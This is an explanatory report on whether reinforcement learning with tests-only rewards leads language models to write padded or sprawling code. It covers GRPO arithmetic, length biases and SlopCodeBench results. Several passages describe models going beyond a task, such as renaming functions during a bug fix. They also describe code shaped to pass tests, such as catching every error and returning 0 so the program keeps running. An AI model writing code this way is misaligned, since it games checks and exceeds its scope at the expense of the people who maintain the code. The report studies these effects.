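# Does reinforcement learning on single short tasks make language models write over-long code?

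## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of the world's new software. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and code, then usually learns to imitate worked examples. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can run an answer and check it.

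Programmers who review code written by language models often find too much of it. "Over-long code" here covers both padding and sprawl. Padding is code that one could remove without changing any required behaviour. Sprawl is changes that go beyond the task, as when an agent asked to fix one bug also renames three functions. A common hypothesis is that training causes the excess code. The model trains on one self-contained task at a time and is rewarded for meeting fixed criteria, usually passing tests. The reward doesn't measure how much effort it will take to read or change the code later.

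The hypothesis is that language models write over-long code and that the training objective causes this. These two claims need different evidence, because the code could easily be over-long for some other reason.

### How a coding model trains

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI described the training loop in close to its simplest form in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model receives a task, say a problem from a programming competition, and writes 16 separate answers, which differ because chance plays a part in choosing each token. A program runs each answer against a fixed set of test cases and turns the outcome into a number, the reward. (Answers in the required format earn a further reward, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

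advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely. To keep the model from changing too much, the training limits how much any one attempt can affect a single update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 tasks and therefore 512 attempts. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the lines that made it pass.

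One such attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is an episode. The horizon is how far into the future consequences still count toward the reward. People often confuse the two, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the difference. The team trained a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. For part of its training material, the team collected pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from GitHub and split each one into the buggy code, the human fix and the tests that distinguish them. The agent starts from the buggy code, and its reward depends on whether it completes the task. The average episode grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. The Qwen Team calls this a long-horizon ability, which is correct if the term means taking many steps. The horizon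 of the reward did not change, because it still ended at the final check.

A short-horizon objective is a reward based only on what happens within one short task, where "short" refers to how far the consequences reach, not the number of steps. A tests-only reward depends only on whether the code passes a fixed set of tests. A quality-aware reward also depends on properties such as size, readability or scope. Real training recipes fall between these two types. For example, the Qwen Team subtracts reward when an agent exceeds its turn limit and penalises malformed tool calls, but describes no penalty for a large or unreadable change.

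### Four things called long

The complaint that a model is "too verbose" can refer to any of four quantities.

Response length is the number of tokens the model produces, including its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, average response length grew steadily through training and jumped when the laboratory raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. That growth is not evidence about code length, because a model can produce ten thousand tokens of reasoning before writing a five-line function. Kadam (2026), who reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code in *Beyond Passing Tests*, knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning yields verbose code.

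Lines of code measure the length of the finished program. A patch is the set of edits to existing code that completes a task, and its size is usually the number of lines added and removed. A large patch can make the program shorter, for example by deleting 300 lines of dead code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, defines verbosity as the share of lines of code that are redundant. A line counts as redundant if it matches one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as rebuilding a list by hand where a filter would do, or if it is part of duplicated code. The score ranges from 0 to 1, so programs of different sizes can be compared, but it can fall even as redundant code grows if the useful code grows faster.

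The hypothesis is about padding and sprawl, which the share of redundant lines measures most directly. Lines of code and patch size are useful only when compared with another solution to the same task, because a longer program may simply do more. Ideally, that other solution is the reference patch, which is the human developers' own change. The hypothesis does not cover response length.

### The thread and its example

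The hypothesis in this form goes back at least to a 2025 thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. The thread is in *faul_sname's Shortform*, a page of short posts opened in December 2023. The user faul_sname observed that models had become better at writing working code but worse at writing clean, idiomatic code. The post illustrates this with two versions of one function, one in the style of the original GPT-4 and one in the style of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but does not present them as recorded outputs.

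The function performs a multi-source breadth-first search, which finds how many links separate each node in a network from the nearest of several starting nodes. It puts the starting nodes in a queue at distance 0. It then repeatedly takes the node at the front, gives each neighbour not yet reached a distance one greater than that node's, and adds the neighbour to the back of the queue.

The short version does this in 14 lines. faul_sname labels it clear, idiomatic and broken. Its last line looks up a single distance at `dest_index`, which the function never defines, so Python stops with an error unless the surrounding program defines that name. Replacing the line with `return distances` makes the function correct on every well-formed network. None of the checks in the long version would have caught this mistake.

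The long version has 30 lines of statements and another 20 of comments and documentation. According to the post, it "will definitely work". That is right for valid input, but for invalid input it mostly means that the code will not crash. On a chain of five nodes with a start at each end, the long version returns the distances 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The short version does the same once its last line is corrected, and the two then agree on any other well-formed input. Given a network of three nodes and a starting node numbered 7, the corrected short version stops with an error, while the long one silently ignores the impossible start and reports every node as unreachable. The long version does better with a start of −1, which it discards, whereas the short version counts backwards and starts from the last node without warning.

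Half of the 30 statement lines are candidates for removal:

| What the lines do | Why they can go | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Return early if the network or the list of starts is empty | The main loops produce the same result on empty input | 4 |
| Remove duplicate starts | A repeated start receives distance 0 twice, which does no harm | 1 |
| Check that a node taken from the queue exists | Only existing nodes ever enter the queue | 1 |
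| Correct the distance if a shorter path turns up | The search always reaches a node by a shortest path first, so the condition is never true | 3 |
| Keep a separate set of visited nodes | The list of distances already holds this, since −1 marks an unreached node | 3 |
| Skip starts and neighbours that do not exist | Removable only if the task guarantees valid input | 3 |

Removing all fifteen lines, with small repairs to the code around them, leaves fifteen lines, one more than the short version. Twelve of the removed lines are padding for any caller who respects the function's declared input types. The three in the last row are padding only if the task guarantees valid input. Otherwise they are a decision about how to handle errors, arguably a poor one, which is why the definition of padding refers to required behaviour. Recognising the lines for a "shorter path" as dead code takes a small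 proof about the order of the queue, so a pattern matcher of the kind that Orlanski and colleagues use would probably miss them.

Comments are a separate matter, since a reader may want them. Another user in the thread, p, had noticed OpenAI's o3 leaving comments out and even deleting existing ones, and wondered whether smaller code earned better rewards. This is one person's impression, but it suggests the opposite of the hypothesis.

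### Two explanations

faul_sname explains the change by what training punishes. The older model learned to write code resembling what people had published, and further training then tuned it to please human raters. Newer models have to produce code that runs. Idiomatic code with a bug in it loses the reward, while a redundant check costs little or nothing, so checks accumulate.

The post assumes that the code must work on the first try, which is no longer always true. An agent trained as in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* can run its code, read the error and try again dozens of times before the final check. It therefore has less need to guard in advance against mistakes it could find by running the code, though it still has reason to guard against failing hidden tests.

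Others arrived at much the same idea. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joked in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program unless other code catches them. The forum essay *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* describes a function that fetches a number from a database, catches any error, logs a warning and returns 0. Code that calls the function cannot tell a true zero from a lost connection, which is serious if the number is a price. The extra lines are not padding in the strict sense, since removing them changes what the function does, for the better. Training can reward these lines, not just fail to penalize them, because a test that only checks whether the program keeps running is more likely to pass with them.

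Bronson Schoen offered the thread's other explanation in a reply about half a year after the original post. Schoen's best guess was that models write this way because in training "they never have to maintain code they wrote", and that their code would become very clean once they had to work on it for longer. Schoen points to consequences outside the training episode, while faul_sname describes an imbalance among those inside it.

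The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If models write redundant checks because the reward penalizes them too little, a designer can raise the penalty without lengthening the horizon. faul_sname suggested roughly this in reply to Schoen, arguing that language models already review code well enough to catch many of these faults, so their reviews could feed into the reward. But if the cause is that models never have to work with their code later, a penalty set within the episode only estimates the problems the code would cause, and the estimate may be bad.

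### The chain of premises

Put together, the hypothesis is an argument in four steps:

1. The code that these models write is over-long.
2. The excess costs something to whoever works on the code next, and that cost falls after the episode.
3. The reward does not count that cost.
4. Training therefore favours over-long code.

The claim that models write over-long code would be false if their patches were no larger than the reference patches for the same tasks and had no greater share of redundant lines. Orlanski and colleagues found agents' programs more verbose than human repositories, but Kadam cites a comparison in which models wrote code "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. Both findings can be true, because a self-contained benchmark function leaves less room for bloat than a program extended many times.

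Two findings would count against the claim that padded code does its harm later. One is that people and agents change padded code as quickly and safely as lean code, so the padding does no harm. The other is that the harm comes early. An agent that has to reread its own bloated files for a hundred turns may run out of turns, and a penalty like the Qwen Team's would then lower its reward within the episode. Orlanski and colleagues give an example of harm that does come late. An agent writes a code-search program for Python files and builds Python-specific details into all of it, which causes problems only when later instructions add JavaScript, C++ and then three more languages. A test of the first version alone would miss these problems, though they come from a rigid design rather than surplus lines.

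The hypothesis assumes that rewards ignore the drawbacks of over-long code, so a training recipe that scored size or readability would be a counterexample. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers published from 2018 to 2025. The main reward for writing programs from descriptions, resolving reported issues and repairing bugs usually came from running the code, typically against tests. Some recipes also reward qualities such as readability, mostly as an addition to the main reward, and the survey recommends applying these rewards only once the code works. The assumption therefore holds for most published recipes, but not all. For the leading commercial models it is largely a guess, and even Karpathy began that October post by saying he didn't know what the laboratories were doing.

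The hardest part of the hypothesis to justify is its "therefore", the step from a reward that ignores padding to a model that learns to pad. Ignoring padding does not encourage it, so something else must, for instance guards that occasionally rescue an attempt that would have failed. Evidence against this last step would include models padding just as much before reinforcement learning as after it, padding staying flat while pass rates climbed, or code staying as long as before when the reward penalized padding and everything else was held fixed. The contrast between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 that started the thread cannot settle the question, because the models come from different companies and differ in their data and design as well as in their reinforcement learning.

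## What a pass-or-fail reward favours in theory

A tests-only reward can favour padding if extra lines sometimes make an attempt pass when it would otherwise have failed. A small calculation shows how much the extra lines must raise the pass rate for this to happen.

### The price of a line

Suppose a model has two habits for one kind of task (all numbers here are invented). With the short habit, it writes 20 lines and passes the tests 80% of the time. With the padded habit, it adds 30 lines of checks and fallbacks and passes 86% of the time, because the additions occasionally let a program pass despite a mistake in its main logic. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, each habit's average reward equals its chance of passing, 0.80 or 0.86. Training on a tests-only reward therefore shifts the model towards the padded habit.

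Subtracting a penalty c for every line changes the averages:

- short habit: 0.80 − 20c
- padded habit: 0.86 − 50c

The padded and short habits earn the same average reward when 30c = 0.06, which gives a penalty of c = 0.002 per line. With a penalty of 0.001, the padded habit still earns more, at 0.81 compared with 0.78. With a penalty of 0.003, the short habit earns more, at 0.74 compared with 0.71. In general, the break-even penalty per line is the gain in pass chance divided by the number of extra lines.

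A pass-or-fail reward can favour adding the 30 lines of checks because they raise the pass rate, even though nearly every program that passes would pass without them. In 80 of 100 attempts, the core is right and the checks have no effect. In 6, the checks make a program pass that would otherwise fail, and in the other 14 the program fails anyway. The 30 lines could therefore be deleted from 80 of the 86 passing programs, or 93%, without changing any test result.

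The incentive to pad shrinks as the model improves. If short code already passes 99% of the time, padding can add at most 0.01 to the average reward, and a penalty of about 0.0003 per line would cancel that gain. A tests-only reward therefore favours padding most on tasks that the model often fails. Even on those tasks, the effect within any one group of attempts is small. In a group of 16, half short and half padded, the padded attempts have an average advantage of about +0.08 and the short ones about −0.08, while the advantages of a pass and a failure differ by about 2.7. However, DeepSeek-AI's run included more than five million attempts, enough for a small, steady difference to add up.

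GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also complicates the break-even point. In a group where all 16 attempts pass, rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the division scales those differences up. If half of such a group is short and half padded, the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the padded ones −1, whether the penalty is 0.002 per line or a hundredth of that. In the example, all 16 attempts pass in about one group in twenty. If both habits passed 97% of the time, this would happen in six groups in ten, and a penalty well below the break-even value could then be enough to favour short code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding agent in the company's editor, describes a recipe that leaves out the division because small differences in behaviour get "massively upweighted" when every attempt is equally correct.

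### Extra lines that change nothing, or do harm

Now suppose the 30 lines have no effect on the pass chance, which is 80% either way. GRPO reinforces every line of a passing program, including the useless ones, and discourages every line of a failing program. At an 80% pass rate, a pass has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure has one of −2, so the average push on a useless line is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

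The cancellation applies to any part of the reward that doesn't depend on which token the model chose. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and that part of the reward contributes nothing to the training update on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the algebra in its derivation of the update.

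If padding doesn't change the chance of passing a task, a tests-only reward on that task neither encourages nor discourages it, so the padding must have another source. The model may have learned it in earlier training. It may also have arisen by chance, because updates that cancel on average don't cancel exactly over a finite number of attempts, and the reward doesn't correct any resulting drift. Or it may come from other tasks. A model uses one set of weights for all tasks, so a habit of adding checks that helps on hard tasks may carry over to easy ones where it does nothing. The objective would then still be the cause, but a study of the easy tasks alone would find no incentive to pad.

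Extra lines can also contain mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the checks rescue 30% of the programs that would otherwise fail, which raises the pass rate from 80% to 86% as before, but that each of the 30 added lines has a 0.2% chance of breaking a program that would otherwise pass. The pass rate then drops to about 81%, which removes most of the gain. At 0.3% per line it drops to about 79%, and a tests-only reward favours the short habit even without a length penalty. The two habits break even at about 0.24% per line, or one fatal mistake per 415 lines.

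faul_sname's explanation requires the lines a model adds to prevent more failures than they cause. It is hard to guess whether they do in real models, because a better model makes fewer mistakes in the added lines but also leaves fewer failures for them to prevent.

### Horizon and criteria are separate choices

Suppose the model also has to extend the same code in five later tasks, each worth 1 for a pass. If padding lowers the chance of passing each later task by more than 0.012, it loses more reward on them than the 0.06 it gained on the first task, and the short habit earns more even though the reward still depends only on tests. If padding doesn't affect the later tasks, including them makes no difference to the comparison. If the checks help with the later tasks too, including them strengthens the case for padding.

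A designer can therefore change the horizon of the reward or its criteria, and the two changes act on length in different ways:

| | Tests alone | Tests and quality |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | Towards longer code if extra lines raise the pass chance, towards shorter code if they lower it, otherwise no pressure | Extra lines pay only if they gain more in pass chance than they lose in quality score; the direction depends on what the score counts |
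| **A chain of tasks on the same code** | The same, plus pressure towards shorter code if extra lines make later passes less likely | Both pressures at once; the score can also stand in for costs to human readers, which no test in the chain measures |

On LessWrong, faul_sname proposed adding reviews to the reward as a remedy, which would move training from the left column to the right. Schoen's explanation, that models never have to maintain their own code, implies moving training from the top row to the bottom, but neither change guarantees shorter code.

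Competition problems of the kind DeepSeek-AI used belong in the top left. So do some much larger tasks. For its newer model, Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a code base with a large set of tests. The training task is to rebuild the feature, and the tests supply the reward. (The deleted code would make a natural reference patch for judging length, but a reward based on tests makes no use of it.)

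The top right is less uniform than its single label suggests. Cursor describes the reward for Composer 2 as covering correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, so that recipe puts direct pressure on length. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a reward that counts faults, not lines:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

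quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

Here W is a weighted count of the faults that a set of code analysers finds, from 0.5 for an informational note through 2.5 for a medium fault to 10 for a critical one. With these weights, raising the share of tests passed by six percentage points adds 0.018 to the reward. One informational note on an otherwise clean program subtracts 0.167, about nine times as much. A clean program in the right format that fails every test scores 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium fault scores 0.64. Adding a check that the analysers flag would therefore hardly ever raise the reward if it fixed only a few failures.

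Whether this makes code shorter depends on which faults the analysers flag. They flag unused functions and imports, which are padding, and overly broad exception handling, which is the habit Karpathy joked about. They also flag missing documentation and type annotations, and fixing those adds text.

### A length bias inside GRPO

The training algorithm can put pressure on length even when the reward does not. Liu and colleagues found such a pressure in the original form of GRPO. Leaving out the limit on the size of each update, the quantity that GRPO maximizes is

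J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

where G is the number of responses in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens and Aᵢ is its advantage. The last symbol, ρᵢₜ, is the probability of token t under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.

The problem comes from dividing by |oᵢ|, which makes the push on each token proportional to Aᵢ/|oᵢ| instead of Aᵢ. This has the same effect as shrinking the advantage of long responses. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the downward push. The update therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and, because the division also weakens upward pushes, short answers among the right ones.

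Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides every response's push by the same constant, for instance the maximum length allowed, and drops the division by the standard deviation. The next table shows the push per token, in ten-thousandths, for a group where 4 of 16 responses are right, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek-AI's method. The constant is 10,000 tokens. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

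| Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +34.6 | +0.75 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +3.5 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −11.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1.2 | −0.25 |

Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both methods as the reward rose, so part of the growth seems to have been useful. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but mostly did not under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

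The effect on average length is less clear, because the two halves of the bias pull in opposite directions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so the net effect is "not very significant". Where one kind dominates, high accuracy should shorten responses and low accuracy should lengthen them. That fits with what Liu and colleagues saw, since wrong answers can grow a great deal while the average moves less. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in another small model: under the original averaging, its wrong responses tended to be longer than its right ones. (Hard problems probably draw out responses that are both long and wrong, so the averaging need not explain all of that gap.)

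*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the distortion comes from how GRPO normalizes and averages, not from the verifiable reward. A laboratory could remove this bias by changing one line of code and still train on single short tasks with a tests-only reward. The hypothesis is about the objective, so even if the bias did lengthen code, it would be a rival explanation rather than support for the hypothesis.

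### Which recipes still have the bias

The same bias appears in code for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so the division does no harm.

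By late 2026 the main open training libraries had mostly dropped GRPO's original averaging, which divides each response's loss by its length. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used library, cites Liu and colleagues as the reason for the change. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists the original averaging as an option, but the library's default and all of its example scripts use a different one. AReaL, another library, removed the length division from its default GRPO settings. However, swift's *Loss Types* still presents the original averaging as the standard GRPO loss.

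Published recipes vary more. Cursor removed the term for Composer 2, citing the length bias, and *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which concerns a vision model, adopts the full correction. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses the original formula, which also appears in Robeyns and Aitchison's paper. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), a recipe from November for training agents, averages over the tokens of each conversation first to stop long conversations from dominating the update. The bias also survives in some of GRPO's successors. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, it affects training more in GSPO, which compares probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens, than in GRPO. The formula Hugging Face gives for SAPO, a method from the Qwen Team, still divides by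 the length of each response.

Most of the libraries that changed chose a default other than Dr. GRPO. Hugging Face and verl divide the summed loss by the total number of tokens across responses. All responses in a group then share the same divisor, so long wrong answers are no longer penalised less per token than short ones. Hugging Face notes that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the divisor still depends on the lengths of the responses.

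As a side effect, it makes the total weight of the right answers, and of the wrong ones, depend on their average length, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive in *Balanced Aggregation*. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, they carry twice the weight, and the update mostly makes tokens less likely. In the paper's experiments with two models and two sets of mathematics problems, neither way of averaging consistently led to higher accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the order of averaging as a choice that most people don't know they are making.

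Removing the bias seems to do little harm. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* lists noisier updates as the drawback. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found Dr. GRPO slightly more accurate than the standard version in short runs on school mathematics with a billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard version, a difference no larger than the spread between the runs.

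### The older bias in preference training

Before tests became a common source of reward, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to raise its score from the reward model. This also made answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement was due to length.

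The researchers trained versions of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three preference datasets. Average answers grew from 100 tokens to 230 on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. They then grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared the reward before and after training within each bin. With length held fixed in this way, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on the general questions, compared with 27% in dialogue and 53% on the technical questions, where answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

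A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the general questions, simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. The judges weren't simply choosing the longer answer. The answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens but was preferred only 48% of the time.

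Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. On the general questions, people had preferred the longer answer in only about 56% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, because length was one of the few features it could learn easily. With data balanced by length, answers to the technical questions came out shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to those from standard training. In dialogue, balancing the data barely lowered the correlation.

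A set of tests does not favour longer code in this way, since it returns the same result for long and short programs that behave identically. If preference training lengthens code, that would also fit poorly with the account in the LessWrong thread, where the short, idiomatic function is in the style of the older model, which faul_sname describes as tuned to please human raters.

### From response length to code length

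Both biases concern the length of the whole response. Kadam names both as plausible causes of verbose code but says neither had been studied directly for its effect on code quality.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the GRPO bias would reach code only in some settings. At ten tokens per line, 30 lines of padding add 300 tokens. In a wrong response of 10,000 tokens, that reduces the penalty on each token by about 3%. Most of such a response is reasoning, so the model has far more room to lengthen its reasoning than its code. If the response is a bare function of 200 tokens, the same padding reduces the penalty by 60%, and the pressure on code could matter. Even then, it would apply only to programs that fail, because the bias favours brevity in programs that pass, which are the ones people are likely to keep.

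However, a model's reasoning can end up in its code. During the training of Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model starting to leave long chains of thought in code comments. Cursor also penalizes overall effort, including thinking tokens, which might have encouraged this, but that is a guess. Moving reasoning into comments would not avoid the penalty entirely, because agents write code through tool calls, and the tokens spent on those count too.

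## Measurements of code length and redundancy on benchmarks

The theory matters only if models do write over-long code. The most detailed evidence comes from Orlanski and colleagues and their benchmark, *SlopCodeBench*.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has already written, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure that it must later extend. It never sees the tests. The standard prompt asks for a program that fully satisfies the specification and doesn't mention quality. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models this way, all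 writing Python.

Their verbosity score, the share of redundant lines, is

verbosity = (lines matching a wasteful pattern + duplicated lines − lines that are both) ÷ all lines of code

Suppose a 100-line program has 20 lines that match patterns and 10 duplicated lines (two copies of a five-line block), with 4 lines in both groups. Its verbosity is (20 + 10 − 4) ÷ 100 = 0.26. If the agent then needs a variant of a 12-line function with no flagged lines, and copies the function and edits one value, the program grows to 112 lines. Both copies count as duplicated, so verbosity rises to (26 + 24) ÷ 112 = 0.45. Merging the two functions would remove only about 12 lines, so a verbosity of 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the program is padding. The score is better for ranking programs than for measuring how much of their code is waste.

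The benchmark's other measure, structural erosion, is the extent to which a program's branching is concentrated in a few functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its number of decision points plus one.

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

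A program with one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines (mass 72) and four functions, each with complexity 3 and 9 lines (mass 9 each), has an erosion of 72 ÷ 108, or 0.67. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from complexity 13 and 38 lines to complexity 92 and 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its mass rose eighteenfold. The agent had dropped Python's standard tool for reading command-line options and handled each of seven options with its own pair of near-identical branches. Erosion does not measure length, since a short program can have all its logic in one function.

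### Agents' code against human repositories

Agents' programs had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 across 473 open-source Python repositories. Only 18 of the repositories scored above the agents' average. Erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the repositories.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs and in 68% of the human projects. The agents' verbosity grew faster per step, by 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with a human median of 0.0022 per sampled commit (a commit is one saved set of changes). But the steps differ in size, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program while a commit may change a few lines of a large one. Over a full run, the agents' rate adds up to about 0.06, which is about as much as a typical human project gains over its entire sampled history of up to 30 commits.

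By the same arithmetic, little of the gap comes from repeated extension. If verbosity averages 0.44 and rises by only about 0.06, the first version of the program must already score about 0.41, more than twice the human level. Writing that first version is a single self-contained task, the kind the hypothesis is about.

The growth is mostly copying. Duplication rose by 96% over a run, while the density of lines matching wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski's post on an earlier version of the benchmark, gives an example from a digital circuit simulator. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading binary and hexadecimal numbers. The fourth checkpoint added a third logical value, X, for "unknown". The agent copied the function and changed the copy to accept X, then did much the same with a 150-line class that evaluates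 circuits. It added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining checkpoints without merging the copies.

Copying like this fits Schoen's explanation, that models never have to maintain their own code. It also fits faul_sname's, because when only tests count, adding a second function next to a working one is safer than editing it, which can break tests that already pass.

Agents start with more wasteful patterns than duplicates, then add more duplicates as they work. An earlier version of *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, listed the two components separately. Wasteful patterns matched 23% to 38% of lines, depending on the run, while duplicates made up 5% to 15%.

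### How fair the comparison is

The gap doesn't seem to come from comparing programs written in an afternoon with mature repositories. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average verbosity of 0.21, compared with 0.19 for major projects with over 10,000, and most of the human projects were less verbose when they were younger. AI-written contributions haven't changed the human figure much either. In repositories with enough history before and after January 2024, the median change in verbosity was +0.002.

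A more serious worry is that the patterns may catch agents' habits better than people's, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote them partly from wasteful code they had seen agents produce. They also didn't have human programmers solve the same 36 problems, which would have been the natural comparison. Command-line tools and web services with strict error formats may need more repetitive code than the average library.

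Absolute scores also change when the patterns change. Snorkel AI's earlier leaderboard gave Claude Opus 4.5 a verbosity of 0.30, and the paper gives it 0.43. The cost per checkpoint is identical in both, so this is almost certainly the same code scored twice. The ratio of agent to human scores has been more stable. Sebastian (2026) quotes averages of 0.33 for agents and 0.15 for established repositories from the paper's first version in *If coding is solved, what now?*, an essay from the software company Earendil. Both averages later rose, but the agents' average stayed a little over twice the human one.

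A high score doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad, either. The widely used library `transformers` scores 0.451, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each model architecture and repeats much of the code across those files. When announcing the benchmark, Orlanski wrote that "slop" referred to surface patterns "without implying a judgment of overall code quality".

The score doesn't count some kinds of excess code. Orlanski compared two models from early 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.6 "copy-pastes and sprawls" while GPT-5.3-Codex builds too many layers of abstraction. A duplicate detector catches the copying but would mostly miss the layers. It would also miss a function that an agent writes from scratch when a library already provides it, since the library's code isn't part of the program. *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler,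 2026), a German trade article on newer benchmarks, reports that agents now write better code but still rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions.

### Differences between models

Among the 15 models in the paper, average verbosity ranged from 0.32 for GPT-5.5 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 also passed the most checkpoints, 14.8%, so low verbosity and working code can occur together. The benchmark scores quality whether or not the code works, and most of the programs included in these averages fail at least one test.

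By November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had 34 runs, including runs of much newer models. Its scores for the older models match the paper's, so the two sets of scores are comparable.

| Model | Effort setting | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.36 | 0.75 |
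| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| *Human repositories* | | *0.19* | *0.34* |

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average, whereas no model in the paper scored lower than 0.32 with the standard prompt. As of late 2026, whether language models write redundant code therefore depends on the model. Erosion has improved less, and even in Astra's programs, more than half of the mass is still in highly branched functions.

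The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run. It has three GPT-5.4 entries whose scores match the paper's results for three different prompts, two of which ask for clean code. Some of the newer scores could therefore be partly due to the prompt.

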